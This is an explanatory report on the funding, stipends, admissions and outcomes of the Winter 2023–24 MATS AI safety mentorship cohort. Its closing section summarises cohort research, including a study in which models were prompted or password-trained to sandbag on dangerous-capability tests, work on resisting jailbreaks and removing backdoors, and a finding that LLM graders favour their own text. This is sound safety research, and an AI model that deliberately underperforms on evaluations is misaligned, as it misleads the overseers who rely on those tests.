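# How the Winter 2023–24 MATS cohort was funded: stipends, institutional grants and Manifund donations

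## What was the Winter 2023–24 MATS program, and who ran it?

MATS is a mentorship program in Berkeley, California, for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. At the time, the name stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Winter 2023–24 program was the fifth cohort, often called MATS 5.0. Its 63 participants, known as scholars, spent ten weeks doing research under experienced mentors, from 8 January to 15 March 2024.

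Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied most of the documented money for the program. DALHAP Investments and donors on Manifund, a website where anyone can fund a posted project, also contributed. A small MATS team ran the program day to day, and two charities, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and AI Safety Support, received Open Philanthropy's grants for it.

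Nearly all the figures about the cohort come from MATS itself, mainly from the retrospective that Rocket, Vaughan and other staff members wrote.

### What scholars and mentors get

MATS handles most of the recruitment and logistics for senior researchers who want to take on a junior one for ten weeks. It advertises the places, collects the applications, and provides housing, an office, seminars and introductions to other researchers. Mentors supply the research direction. In return they get help with their projects, practice at supervising, and sometimes a future employee.

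Every mentor met their scholars at least once a week. By the scholars' estimates, the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each scholar, and the mean was three. MATS staff provided additional support. In earlier cohorts, they had offered optional coaching sessions and had not usually talked to the mentors. For this cohort, they mostly switched to "research management," in which a staff member checked in with a scholar about progress and obstacles and passed what they learned on to the mentor. Of the 56 scholars who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once.

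MATS housed the cohort and provided offices at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley with six buildings. Halfway through, each scholar submitted a research plan explaining which risk from AI the project addressed, how the work might reduce it, and what they would do next. MATS designed this assignment around a grant application because scholars who wanted to continue afterwards would usually need outside money. The ten weeks ended with a two-day symposium of ten-minute talks.

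Rocket and colleagues say the aim is to develop three qualities in a researcher. "Depth" is technical skill in one specialty, "breadth" is knowledge of the field's other agendas, and "taste" is judgment about which questions are worth pursuing and when to drop one.

### The timetable

When MATS (2023) opened applications on 20 October 2023, it planned for most scholars to begin with a two-week Training Phase in January and then do eight weeks of research. The actual program differed somewhat from this plan.

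| Phase | Advertised in October 2023 | As it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8–21 January for most scholars; 20 November–22 December for Neel Nanda's applicants | 20 November–22 December, for Nanda's applicants only |
| Research | 22 January–15 March for most scholars; from 8 January for Nanda's | 8 January–15 March for everyone |
| Extension | 1 April–26 July | 1 April–19 July |

MATS dropped the general Training Phase, citing time constraints and feedback from scholars, and replaced it with seven weekly discussion groups on AI safety strategy, held during the Research Phase. This freed two weeks, which extended the Research Phase from eight weeks to ten. The median scholar attended four of the seven discussions, and more than half of the scholars would have preferred fewer.

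Nanda's applicants were the exception because he also used his Training Phase to select participants. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. He admitted 30 people to a remote course that lasted nearly five weeks and ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He then chose ten of them for Berkeley, mainly based on their work in the sprint. Another 14 people audited the course knowing they could not go further.

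Scholars could apply to an optional Extension Phase to continue their projects for a few more months with less supervision. MATS based its decisions on the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan, and whether the scholar had secured independent funding. Fifty applied and MATS accepted 36, with two more decisions pending when the retrospective came out. Of the 36, 56% went to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for the field, and 11% stayed in Berkeley at another shared office, FAR Labs. The rest worked remotely.

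### The separation from Stanford's SERI

MATS began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* page describes SERI as a collaboration between Stanford faculty and students, launched in May 2020, to reduce global catastrophic risks.

Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that he was one of five participants in a pilot called SERI MATS, a part-time online reading group followed by two months of research. He gave the organisers advice about running it, and they invited him to help with the next round. The two founders then left. Oliver Zhang went to co-found another AI safety organisation, and Victor Warlop left after helping with one more program. Christian Smith joined soon after, and he and Kidd have run MATS since.

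SERI's name stayed on the program after that change of leadership. SERI (2022) announced the second cohort, and in spring 2023, MATS (2023) still invited applications to the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program" for the summer. By October, the call for the winter cohort referred to "MATS (previously SERI MATS)".

Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions changed over the same months. In June 2023 it made grants for the fourth cohort to BERI and AI Safety Support, both to support a collaboration with SERI, and described MATS as SERI's program in both cases. The November 2023 descriptions no longer mentioned SERI. One grant supported BERI's "collaboration with AI Safety Support", and the corresponding grant supported AI Safety Support's collaboration with BERI on the Winter 2023–24 program.

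MATS does not appear to have published a date or a reason for leaving SERI. The two changes of wording place the public break between June and October 2023, making the winter cohort the first that MATS advertised without SERI's name. They are good evidence of the change in branding but weaker evidence of who was in charge. Kidd was already choosing mentors for the second program in 2022, so MATS may have been independent in practice before it changed its name. Grant descriptions can also be out of date, since funders tend to reuse their own text.

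MATS continued to receive money through the same two organisations, BERI and AI Safety Support, after its tie to Stanford ended. Open Philanthropy had paid BERI for the first MATS program in November 2021 and AI Safety Support for the third in November 2022.

BERI is an independent American charity that describes its main work as helping university research groups with tasks that are hard to get done through a university's own administration. MATS fit that description easily as a Stanford initiative and less well without Stanford, but BERI continued to receive grants and accept donations for the program.

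AI Safety Support had the narrower role of paying the scholars' stipends, which were cash grants for living costs. MATS covered housing and office space and reimbursed travel and computing costs, but otherwise gave scholars no money directly.

When a would-be donor asked on the program's Manifund page whether MATS was a registered charity, Austin Chen of Manifund was not sure, but offered to take the money and forward it. By then, the donor had worked out that they could also give to BERI with a note mentioning MATS. According to the page, MATS had eight full-time staff.

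The arrangement did not last much longer. In the next round, Open Philanthropy made grants to MATS Research, which is now MATS's own registered charity. The program has since grown well beyond its 2024 size. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, put the number of alumni at 446.

### How many people applied, and who chose them

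MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15%). Five of them took part entirely remotely. The 63 include the ten people who reached Berkeley through Nanda's course, but not the course's other trainees.

Applicants applied to one or more specific mentors, whose acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Most mentors set demanding questions. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him their progress. Another mentor, David "davidad" Dalrymple, asked for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and why they preferred it. MATS accepted that these questions would put off some promising people. It reasoned that most of the program's value would come from a few exceptional scholars, so it preferred to turn away a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one.

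The number of research mentors is less certain. In their retrospective, Rocket and colleagues first give it as 20 and later as 23, without explaining the difference. A list naming seven returning mentors and 16 new ones supports the higher figure. Three people whom MATS advertised as mentors in October, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Owain Evans, are not on the final list, and four others were added.

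On either count, the number of mentors grew much faster than the number of scholars. MATS hosted 60 scholars with 15 mentors the previous summer, an average of four scholars per mentor, compared with about three in the winter. Part of the drop may be due to the number of first-time mentors, who might sensibly start with one or two scholars. But limited funding left many mentors with fewer scholars than they wanted.

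### How the shortage of money shaped admission

MATS chose its mentors first and let them pick their own scholars, on the view that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The number of scholars MATS could support depended on its funding, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. Kidd told Into AI Safety that in the early days Open Philanthropy's grant managers discussed with MATS which kinds of research they wanted to support, and that these discussions became less common as they came to trust MATS's process.

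MATS did not have enough money to fund every scholar the mentors would have taken for the winter cohort. Each mentor set a maximum number of scholars. Within those limits, the MATS Executive, the program's leadership, gave each place to the mentor for whom one more scholar seemed most valuable.

An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any, because even the fourth would gain more there than a first scholar would elsewhere. But an experienced mentor's eighth scholar might add less than a new mentor's first, so scholars were neither divided equally nor assigned to fill up the best mentors first. These judgments about expected value considered how far a mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk and what the mentor would do without MATS. A mentor with a steady supply of university students, for example, had less need of the program. The executive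 also considered the balance between research agendas, which a cohort of 60 could tilt because, by its estimate, there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers in the world.

Money limited the size of this cohort more than mentors' time did, although MATS had long described mentors' time as its limiting constraint. Mentors' time was scarce, and 95% of them said an additional scholar would take hours from their own projects. But the maximum number of scholars each mentor set already allowed for this, at least roughly, and the cohort was still smaller than those maximums combined. Another donation could therefore have funded another place without MATS recruiting another mentor.

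The shortage affected the selection process too. MATS had hired CodeSignal, a testing company, to check applicants' programming skills so that mentors doing experimental work would not have to. But MATS could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. This used up some of the time the tests were supposed to save. One mentor complained of mixed messages about whether coding interviews were available, and none took place for that mentor's applicants.

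MATS was also unlikely to save significant funds for a later cohort while it could spend them on one more scholar in this one, because the applicants who only just missed out were generally quite talented. Rocket and colleagues call their approach "greedy", in the programmer's sense of taking the best available step now without planning far ahead. MATS could offer more places that winter because scholars received a lower hourly stipend than the summer cohort had, and because donors on Manifund paid for about 8.5 additional people.

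## How much were scholars paid, and why was the rate cut?

Scholars in the winter cohort received $30 an hour ($4,800 a month), or $12,000 for ten 40-hour weeks. The previous summer's rate was $40 an hour. MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, chose the lower rate after many alumni told MATS in a survey that they would have come for less. MATS used the savings to admit more people.

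### What scholars received

Because MATS paid separately for housing, meals, office space, travel and computing, scholars could use most of the $12,000 for other things, such as rent on a home elsewhere or savings for after the program. The stipend was a little over half of the $22,400 that each extra place cost.

AI Safety Support offered the money as a grant to scholars who completed the program. But Rocket and colleagues also describe scholars as having "just received a grant" when the program started, so they seem to have received at least some of the money by then. In October, MATS (2023) advertised the $12,000 for two weeks of training and eight of research. After MATS dropped the general Training Phase, the same sum paid for ten weeks of research.

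The hourly rate fell by a quarter, from $40 in the summer to $30 in the winter. The total for the Research Phase fell by only $800, from $12,800 to $12,000, because the winter phase lasted ten weeks instead of eight.

This comparison leaves out the summer's Training Phase, which was remote, took 100 hours over four weeks and had its own stipend. In its advertisement for the summer program, SERI MATS (2023) listed the usual payments as $6,000 for training and $16,000 for research. Most winter scholars had no Training Phase and so no training stipend, so their pay for the whole program fell by more than $800.

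The published figures for the summer are also inconsistent. $16,000 for eight weeks is $50 an hour, not $40. One reader of the winter advertisement used the $16,000 figure to calculate that weekly pay had fallen by 41%, and blamed a shortage of funding. MATS replied by citing its alumni survey. In a later alumni report, MATS gave the summer stipend as $4,800 a month, which is the winter rate.

The $40 figure is the most credible of the three. Rocket and colleagues gave it while explaining the cut, and there would have been no cut if summer scholars had already received $4,800 a month. Scholars had "historically" received the $16,000, so that figure may describe earlier cohorts.

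### The alumni survey

On average, the alumni said they would have taken part for $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. This includes the 35% who would have come for nothing. Among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. (The averages do not quite fit together. If 35% answered zero, the overall figure should be about $14.16, but the difference is too small to have affected the decision.)

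MATS and AI Safety Support settled on $30 because it would have satisfied 85% of the alumni, was more than double the average minimum, and was still higher than the stipends at comparable academic mentorship programs.

The 85% figure is the most useful of these because MATS needed to know how many people would turn down $30, which an average doesn't show. The overall average is also low largely because a third of the alumni wanted no money. Among the rest, $30 was 38% above the average minimum, and nearly a quarter would have wanted more than $30.

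MATS asked some of the alumni why their figures were so low. They mentioned savings, other sources of funding, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. Some had expected to earn little while they moved into AI safety. One would have come unpaid but still valued the stipend as a signal that "this is a serious programme that expects to get serious people".

The later MATS report had a similar result. Of the 72 alumni from the first four cohorts who responded in 2024, 30% said they would have come without a stipend. This is only weak confirmation, because the respondents were fewer than half of the people in those cohorts, and many may have answered the earlier survey too.

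### Would the lower rate put good people off?

Rocket and colleagues acknowledge two problems with relying on alumni. The first is hindsight, because alumni already know how much they got out of MATS, while applicants have to guess. The second is survivorship, because anyone who found the old stipend too low never joined and so isn't among the alumni. Rocket and colleagues respond that both problems would exist at any stipend level.

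That is true, but it does not make the survey more accurate. Hindsight probably lowers the amounts people say they would accept, and the size of that effect matters. If it lowered the answers by a quarter, the real average among alumni who wanted some pay would be about $29 an hour, almost as much as the new rate. MATS could have reduced this problem by asking applicants what they needed before they started.

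Survivorship bias matters less for this decision than MATS's own caveat implies. The people MATS risked losing by cutting the rate from $40 to $30 an hour were people it could survey, provided new applicants resembled old ones. Someone who would work for $35 but not for $30 would have joined at the summer rate of $40, and so could be among the alumni, while someone who wanted $60 would have stayed away at either rate. The bias would matter much more if MATS were considering a raise, since the survey gives no idea of who might have come for $50.

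A more serious problem is that MATS believes most of its impact comes from a few exceptional scholars. If so, satisfying 85% of alumni is reassuring only if the other 15% are no more capable than the rest. People with well-paid alternatives might be both more capable and more expensive, and the published survey results do not break down the answers by ability.

MATS had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. It expects some such cases even at the best possible rate, which is reasonable, since it could fund very few scholars at a rate high enough to deter nobody. But one case is little evidence of how many people the cut deterred, because most people who decide against applying have no reason to tell MATS.

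The cut became less risky when Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley that ran two research programs that winter, chose the same rate after MATS did. Applicants deciding between the two therefore had little financial reason to prefer Constellation. MATS could still lose applicants to the tech industry, and 21% of its scholars said they might otherwise have spent the winter at a tech company outside alignment.

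Applications fell only slightly, from 461 in the summer to 429, but the mix of scholars changed. In the summer, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 30% of scholars were students and 13% had a PhD. In the winter, 48% were students and 10% had a PhD. A lower stipend could explain this, because students usually give up less income than people with jobs. The time of year is a poor explanation, since students tend to be freer in the summer. But most of the winter mentors were new and may have preferred different people, and the fall in PhDs amounts to about two scholars.

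The lower rate lasted. MATS (2025) was still offering $12,000 for the summer 2025 program, which had a ten-week Research Phase. For summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $31.25 an hour for a 40-hour week. Applications had meanwhile grown quickly, and MATS counted 1,220 for summer 2024. A shortage of money may have prompted the cut, but MATS evidently saw no pressing need to reverse it.

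### The stipend bill

If all 63 scholars received the full $12,000, their stipends came to $756,000. AI Safety Support also paid 24 of the people in Neel Nanda's Training Phase $4,800 each, equivalent to four full-time weeks at $30 an hour, for a course that lasted nearly five weeks. These payments added $115,200, which would bring the total to $871,200, more than the $732,631 that Open Philanthropy granted AI Safety Support for the program. The actual total may have been lower, because MATS was willing to let some scholars leave early and AI Safety Support may have reduced their stipends accordingly.

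Another 15 people took Nanda's course without a stipend because there was not enough money. Paying them would have cost $72,000, the same as six scholars' Research Phase stipends.

The paid and unpaid trainees total 39, five fewer than the 30 people Nanda admitted and the 14 auditors combined. Rocket and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the unpaid trainees were mostly auditors, and a few of the admitted trainees dropped out. If so, fewer than 15 candidates for Berkeley went without a stipend for lack of money.

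### Did the cut make room for 18 more scholars?

Rocket and colleagues estimate that the $30 rate let MATS accept about 18 more scholars than the summer rate would have. They do not show how they calculated this, so the calculations below are reconstructions from the published figures.

The estimate assumes that the total available for stipends was fixed and that nothing else limited the size of the cohort. At $40 an hour, ten weeks would cost $16,000 per scholar, and each paid trainee would get $6,400 instead of $4,800. Paying the 24 trainees would use $153,600 of the $871,200, leaving $717,600, enough for about 45 scholars, 18 fewer than the 63 who took part. The match is close enough that MATS may well have made a similar estimate.

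But this calculation leaves out the cost of housing, desk space and meals for each extra scholar. If MATS could move money freely between stipends and its other costs, the money for 63 places at $30 an hour ($22,400 each) would have paid for 53 or 54 places at $40 an hour ($26,400 each). The cut would then have made room for only nine or ten more people, or about 11 if the same money also had to cover the trainees' higher pay.

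Both calculations assume that MATS would have run a ten-week program at the old rate. It could instead have kept to the summer's eight weeks, at $12,800 per scholar. The fixed stipend money would then have covered about 56 people, only seven fewer than came. Much of what MATS saved on the hourly rate paid for the two extra weeks.

For a ten-week program, a gain of roughly ten places is more realistic than 18, because lower stipends alone would not have covered housing and food for another 18 people. The stipends came through a separate charity with its own grant, so MATS could not necessarily move money between stipends and housing. But before the program began, MATS had funding for about 50 scholars and was asking donors for $21,000 for each additional one. A stipend was only $12,000, so MATS evidently needed money for the other costs too.

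The rate could also have affected the size of the budget. Rocket and colleagues note that a lower cost per scholar might encourage donations, in which case the cut made room for more people than these calculations suggest. This is plausible for small donors, to whom MATS quoted a price per place. But a large funder might have first decided how many scholars to support and then paid whatever they cost. It would then have given more at $40 an hour, and the cut would have saved it money without adding any places.

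## Who paid for the cohort, and what did Manifund donors add?

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy granted about $3.4 million to the two charities that handled MATS's money, but it tied only $732,631 of this to the winter cohort. Donors on Manifund gave another $190,178, enough to fund about 8.5 of the 63 scholars. DALHAP Investments also gave an undisclosed amount.

### Open Philanthropy's November 2023 grants

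| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | $732,631 | The Winter 2023–24 program |
| BERI (two grants) | $2,641,368 | MATS, with no cohort named |
| Total | $3,373,999 | |

Open Philanthropy named the winter cohort only in its description of the grant to AI Safety Support. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a record kept by Open Philanthropy's main funder, Good Ventures, dates the BERI grants to the same month.

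The total comes to about $53,600 for each of the 63 scholars, but this figure is misleading because the BERI grants probably paid for more than one cohort. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy had given AI Safety Support $1,240,840 and BERI $428,942, or about $27,800 for each of the 60 scholars. The November total was almost twice as much per scholar, even though stipends had fallen. BERI received six times as much as in June.

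Some of the BERI money may have paid for staff and other year-round costs. MATS wrote on its Manifund page that a recent Open Philanthropy grant covered 12 months of "runway costs", meaning the cost of keeping the organization going, but not another cohort. The statement is undated, so it could refer to one of the November grants or an earlier one.

BERI also still had money for MATS after the cohort finished. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, it transferred $1.5 million to MATS's new charity between January and June 2024, including $1 million after the Research Phase ended. Some of this money may have come from other funders, since BERI also accepted their donations for MATS.

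After paying Neel Nanda's trainees, AI Safety Support would have had $617,431 of its Open Philanthropy grant left, enough for 51 scholars' stipends. MATS could already fund about 50 places that November, so Open Philanthropy probably intended the grant for a cohort of about that size. The stipends for the other 12 or so scholars must have come from somewhere else.

### DALHAP Investments and other possible funders

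Rocket and colleagues thank DALHAP Investments, Open Philanthropy and the Manifund donors, and say MATS could not have run the program without their support. They do not say how much DALHAP gave.

Other records do not establish the amount. MATS's list of donations begins in 2024, when MATS became independent of BERI, and BERI's *Transparency* explains that BERI names donors only with their permission. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* does not list DALHAP either, but it compiles BERI's funders from the American tax filings of charities and foundations, where a private investment company would not normally appear.

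Open Philanthropy's stipend grant was enough for about 51 scholars and Manifund donors paid for about 8.5, which leaves roughly three or four scholars in the cohort whom other donors may have funded. At $22,400 each, those places would have cost between $67,000 and $90,000. DALHAP may have paid for them, but it could also have supported staff or other costs, so this range is not an estimate of its donation.

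The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) probably did not give to this cohort directly. MATS named SFF on Manifund as one of the funders it generally approaches, but Rocket and colleagues do not thank SFF. SFF first appears in MATS's list in July 2025, with a donation of $289,000.

An earlier gift through BERI is possible. SFF's 2025 donation came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also handles grants for Open Philanthropy. That foundation gave BERI $4.8 million in 2023, but Grantable's records do not show who supplied the money or which projects it was for.

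Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, may have helped fund a different part of the program. It gave BERI $881,000 in 2023 for several purposes, including "MATS London", which may refer to the Extension Phase. The records do not show how much of the gift was for MATS or which cohort benefited.

### How a Manifund project page works

People who post a project on Manifund say how much money they need, somewhat like on Kickstarter. Manifund says its staff check that a grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, then credit the money to the recipient's Manifund account. The recipient then withdraws it.

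Some donations come from regrantors, people who choose which projects to fund from a budget Manifund gives them. A regrantor can find a project on the site or approach someone directly. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the amount and the reasons for each grant.

In its review of 2023, Manifund reported that an anonymous donor, whom it calls "D", funded five regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Another 11 regrantors had about $50,000 each, mostly from an SFF grant to Manifund. Some SFF money could therefore have reached MATS indirectly.

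### What the donations paid for

In its November 2023 appeal, MATS asked for $210,000–$315,000 to admit 10–15 more scholars at $21,000 each. It also hoped to add as many as seven mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations.

Kidd's public Manifund profile lists the donations to MATS but not the donors. Nine donations arrived before the first withdrawal. The four largest were $150,000, $17,533, $14,000 and $6,000, and the other five totaled $2,645. MATS first withdrew $190,178, the sum of all nine.

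At $22,400 per place, these nine donations would pay for 8.5 scholars, the number Kidd gave when he thanked donors after the program. The match is good evidence that he counted these donations and no later ones. But he probably reached 8.5 by the same division, not by counting particular scholars who would otherwise have missed out.

The donations fell about $20,000 short of the lower end of the appeal's target range. They bought slightly fewer places than MATS had expected because each place cost 7% more than the advertised $21,000. At $21,000 each, the same money would have paid for nine scholars.

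MATS seems to have used the money to give its existing mentors more scholars. It already had funding for 23 mentors when it made the appeal, and the final list also has 23 names. Some of the mentors it hoped to add may still have joined, if they replaced others who dropped out.

Donors funded whole places, not just stipends. Stipends for 8.5 scholars would have cost about $102,000, or 54% of the donations. The other $88,000, about $10,400 per place, presumably went toward housing, food and office space.

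### Who gave the $150,000?

A single donation supplied 79% of the money. It probably came from Tristan Hume, although the evidence is indirect. Rocket and colleagues thank "especially Manifund Regrantor Tristan Hume", which would be odd if someone else had given most of the money.

The size of the donation also suggests it came from a regrantor with a large budget. In 2023, the largest donation to a Manifund project from outside the regranting program was $25,000, and most regrantors had only about $50,000 to give. Hume was already making grants through Manifund that year. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* says he and two other regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, jointly funded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

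But Hubinger, also a mentor in the winter cohort, is another possible source of the $150,000. Manifund mentioned in a later post about regranting that he had made a grant to MATS. It found this grant less exciting than his grants to scholars he had mentored, because the scholars had less funding and MATS was already well known to large funders.

Hubinger's grant could instead be the $80,000 donation that MATS received after its first withdrawal. This would fit the special thanks to Hume for the winter program, but Kidd's list is not enough to confirm it. If Hume gave the $150,000, it most likely came from the budget that D funded, though he could also have used his own money.

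Hume did explain his support on the program's Manifund page, where he wrote that MATS had attracted many impressive people and that he had been impressed by those he met on his visits. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists him among employees of AI labs, as the leader of a performance optimization team.

His example was Marius Hobbhahn, who did interpretability research at MATS and later co-founded Apollo. Hume said Hobbhahn's research had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Hume was therefore judging MATS largely by its earlier participants, which was reasonable since he had to decide before the new cohort had produced anything.

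### Which figures include later cohorts?

By 2026, donations on the Manifund page had reached about $290,000, but only the first $190,178 was for the winter cohort. MATS's second withdrawal, of $81,040, came almost entirely from the $80,000 donation. By then MATS was raising money for summer 2024 at $24,400 per scholar, so the withdrawal would have paid for about three more places. When Kidd later appealed for money for summer 2025, he said Manifund donors had supported about 11 scholars, which roughly fits these figures.

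Manifund's tax filing for 2024 also combines money for different cohorts. According to Grantable, the filing lists $279,583 for MATS Research, which is the sum of the first three withdrawals ($190,178, $81,040 and $8,365). The filing therefore supports the amounts on Kidd's profile, but only part of that money funded the winter program.

MATS's own list includes only the $8,365 as a donation from Manifund in 2024. The two larger sums may have gone through BERI, with Manifund naming MATS Research in its filing as the intended recipient.

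The Manifund page also gives a cost of $35,000 per scholar, which MATS describes as the approximate cost of supporting a scholar through the whole program, excluding staff time. Kidd used the same figure in his appeal for summer 2025. The marginal cost for the winter cohort was different, and dividing the winter donations by $35,000 would give 5.4 scholars instead of 8.5.

| Program | Cost of one more scholar |
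|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24, estimated before the program | $21,000 |
| Winter 2023–24, calculated afterwards | $22,400 |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 |
| Summer 2025 | $35,000 |
| 2026 programs | $40,800 |

Scholars still received $12,000 in summer 2025, so stipends do not explain the increase up to then. If MATS counted the same expenses each time, the other costs of a place more than doubled, from $10,400 to $23,000.

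### How was MATS funded afterwards?

MATS again expected to have too little money for its ideal program in summer 2024, but later told Manifund donors that it needed no more for that cohort. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records two grants in June 2024, totaling $3,382,029, for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programs, and its *AI Safety Support* records separate support for both cohorts through the charity that had paid the winter 2023–24 stipends. Open Philanthropy also gave MATS Research $2,321,550 for research projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort.

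In May 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded MATS a much larger grant of $23.6 million over two years. MATS received $11,823,980 from the funder that July, almost exactly half the award.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together gave MATS about $20 million in 2025, or 96% of the cash donations that MATS lists for the year. Manifund passed along $10,400.

In a later appeal for its 2026 programs, MATS called itself "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but asked for donations to grow. It wanted to expand its summer and winter programs from 100 to 120 participants each, add a third program in the fall, and start a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers.

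## What did the cohort produce?

Winter scholars co-wrote several heavily cited papers, including ones on biased AI graders and models that hide what they can do. Halfway through the program, mentors thought most scholars could publish at a top conference within a year. When MATS followed up with 18 of the scholars in late 2024, three were unemployed. MATS found no clear case among them of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded.

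### Research papers

The list of papers on *Winter 2024*, MATS's web page about the cohort, is not a perfect guide because it includes two co-written by Victoria Krakovna, who is not among the mentors named in the retrospective. Papers with a winter mentor as an author are safer to attribute to the cohort, and several attracted a lot of attention.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by the scholar Arjun Panickssery, Samuel R. Bowman and the mentor Shi Feng, has 449 citations by MATS's count. When a language model grades text, it tends to score its own writing above other writing that human graders consider equally good. The researchers tested whether this happens because the model recognizes its own work. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could, with some accuracy, tell their own text from text by people or other models. They then fine-tuned models and found that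 the better a model recognized its own writing, the more it favored that writing. Simple alternative explanations did not account for the link. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another may therefore get too favorable a result.

Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski worked with Neel Nanda on a way to trace the computation inside a language model. Part of it takes place in layers called MLPs, where a single concept typically involves so many neurons that tracing it neuron by neuron produces a diagram too large to understand. For *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, they trained transcoders, substitutes for these layers that have more units but use only a few at a time. Researchers can trace the computation through those few units and separate the connections that depend on the particular text from those that are the same for every text. Transcoders worked at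 least as well as sparse autoencoders, an established tool for finding concepts in a network, on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. The paper has 131 citations.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and users then find "jailbreaks", prompts that bring it back. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by the mentors Stephen Casper and Asa Cooper Stickland and nine co-authors, describes a possible remedy. During training, an adversary changes the model's internal signals to push it toward a specific harmful behavior, and the model learns to resist. This worked better against jailbreaks than R2D2, a strong existing defense, and took far less computing power. It also helped remove backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by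 a secret trigger) even when the researchers did not know the trigger. The paper has 128 citations.

In *AI Sandbagging* (88 citations), the scholars Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter, the mentor Francis Rhys Ward and two others asked whether a model could deliberately do badly on a safety test. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail questions about dangerous capabilities while still answering harmless ones well. They also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the user gave a password, and the models still did this on a test not used in training. They had less success getting a model to imitate a weaker model's answers. The models were following instructions or training, so the experiments show that they can sandbag, not that they would choose to. But a company that wanted its model to look safer could use the same methods.

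*InterpBench* is a collection of networks trained to use known algorithms, so researchers can test interpretability tools on them. Researchers usually do not know what algorithm a network has learned, so they cannot check whether a tool has found the right one. InterpBench is probably the "benchmarking interp" project that one mentor said would not have happened without MATS.

Other papers from the cohort have been cited much less. *Catastrophic Goodhart* has nine citations and *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* has two; the mentor Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both. This spread fits MATS's belief that a few scholars account for most of its impact. But citations are a rough measure of impact, because a paper on a popular subject can collect hundreds without making AI any safer.

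### How scholars and mentors rated the program

Scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 9.2 out of 10 on average, and mentors rated theirs at 8.2. According to Rocket and colleagues, 38% of scholars considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Half of the others chose their peers.

Scholars also rated their own abilities on ten-point scales at the start and end, with average gains of 1.93 in knowledge of the field, 1.53 in technical skill and 1.35 in research taste. Some scores fell, perhaps because those scholars had learned how much they did not know. The median scholar finished with five more people to ask for career advice and five more potential collaborators, including other scholars.

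MATS asked scholars and mentors how large a grant would have been worth as much as its research management meetings. The median answer was $1,000 among scholars and $3,000 among mentors, and all the answers added up to about $184,000. Nobody had to choose between the meetings and real money, so the total is only a rough sign that people found the meetings useful.

Halfway through the program, mentors judged what each scholar could achieve in the next year "if they wanted to". Of the 56 scholars assessed, mentors thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 9 could found a new AI safety organization.

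These are predictions by mentors who had picked the scholars themselves and had often worked with them for only about five weeks. Mentors also tended to rate scholars' abilities more highly than the scholars rated their own. The scholars may have been too modest, but the mentors also had reason to think well of the people they had chosen.

MATS had no comparison group, so we can't tell from these ratings how much the program helped scholars and how much they reflect the scholars' existing ability. MATS could have tracked the applicants who narrowly missed admission. If those applicants had done nearly as well as the scholars a year later, that would suggest the scholars' results came mostly from MATS selecting strong people.

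The best available substitute is what scholars said they would have done without MATS. About 24% expected to do alignment research on their own and another 13% with a mentor, so more than a third might have worked on alignment anyway, though perhaps less productively. One scholar expected to do "similar research but more independently and with less mentorship". Another 13% expected to take classes.

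Without MATS, 74% of mentors would have put the time into projects they were already pursuing, so some of the scholars' research came at the expense of research by more experienced people. Far fewer mentors than expected said that mentoring had advanced their own research agenda, which Rocket and colleagues attribute mainly to first-time mentors hoping for too much from ten weeks. Mentors did get better at mentoring. One thought this mattered more than the research itself and expected to take on more students three to six months sooner as a result.

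### Who paid for scholars to continue?

To pay for the Extension Phase, 42 scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports many individual AI safety researchers, and 30 received grants. Another five had arrived at MATS with grants they could use.

That makes 35 people with funding, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants to the Extension Phase. The two groups may not match exactly, since Open Philanthropy also funded individual scholars. But MATS counted outside funding in an applicant's favor, and the similar totals suggest that this funding decided many of the applications.

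Rocket and colleagues describe the 42 LTFF applicants as 76% of the cohort, but 42 out of 63 is 67%. A total of about 55 would give 76%, so they may have divided by the number of scholars who answered a survey.

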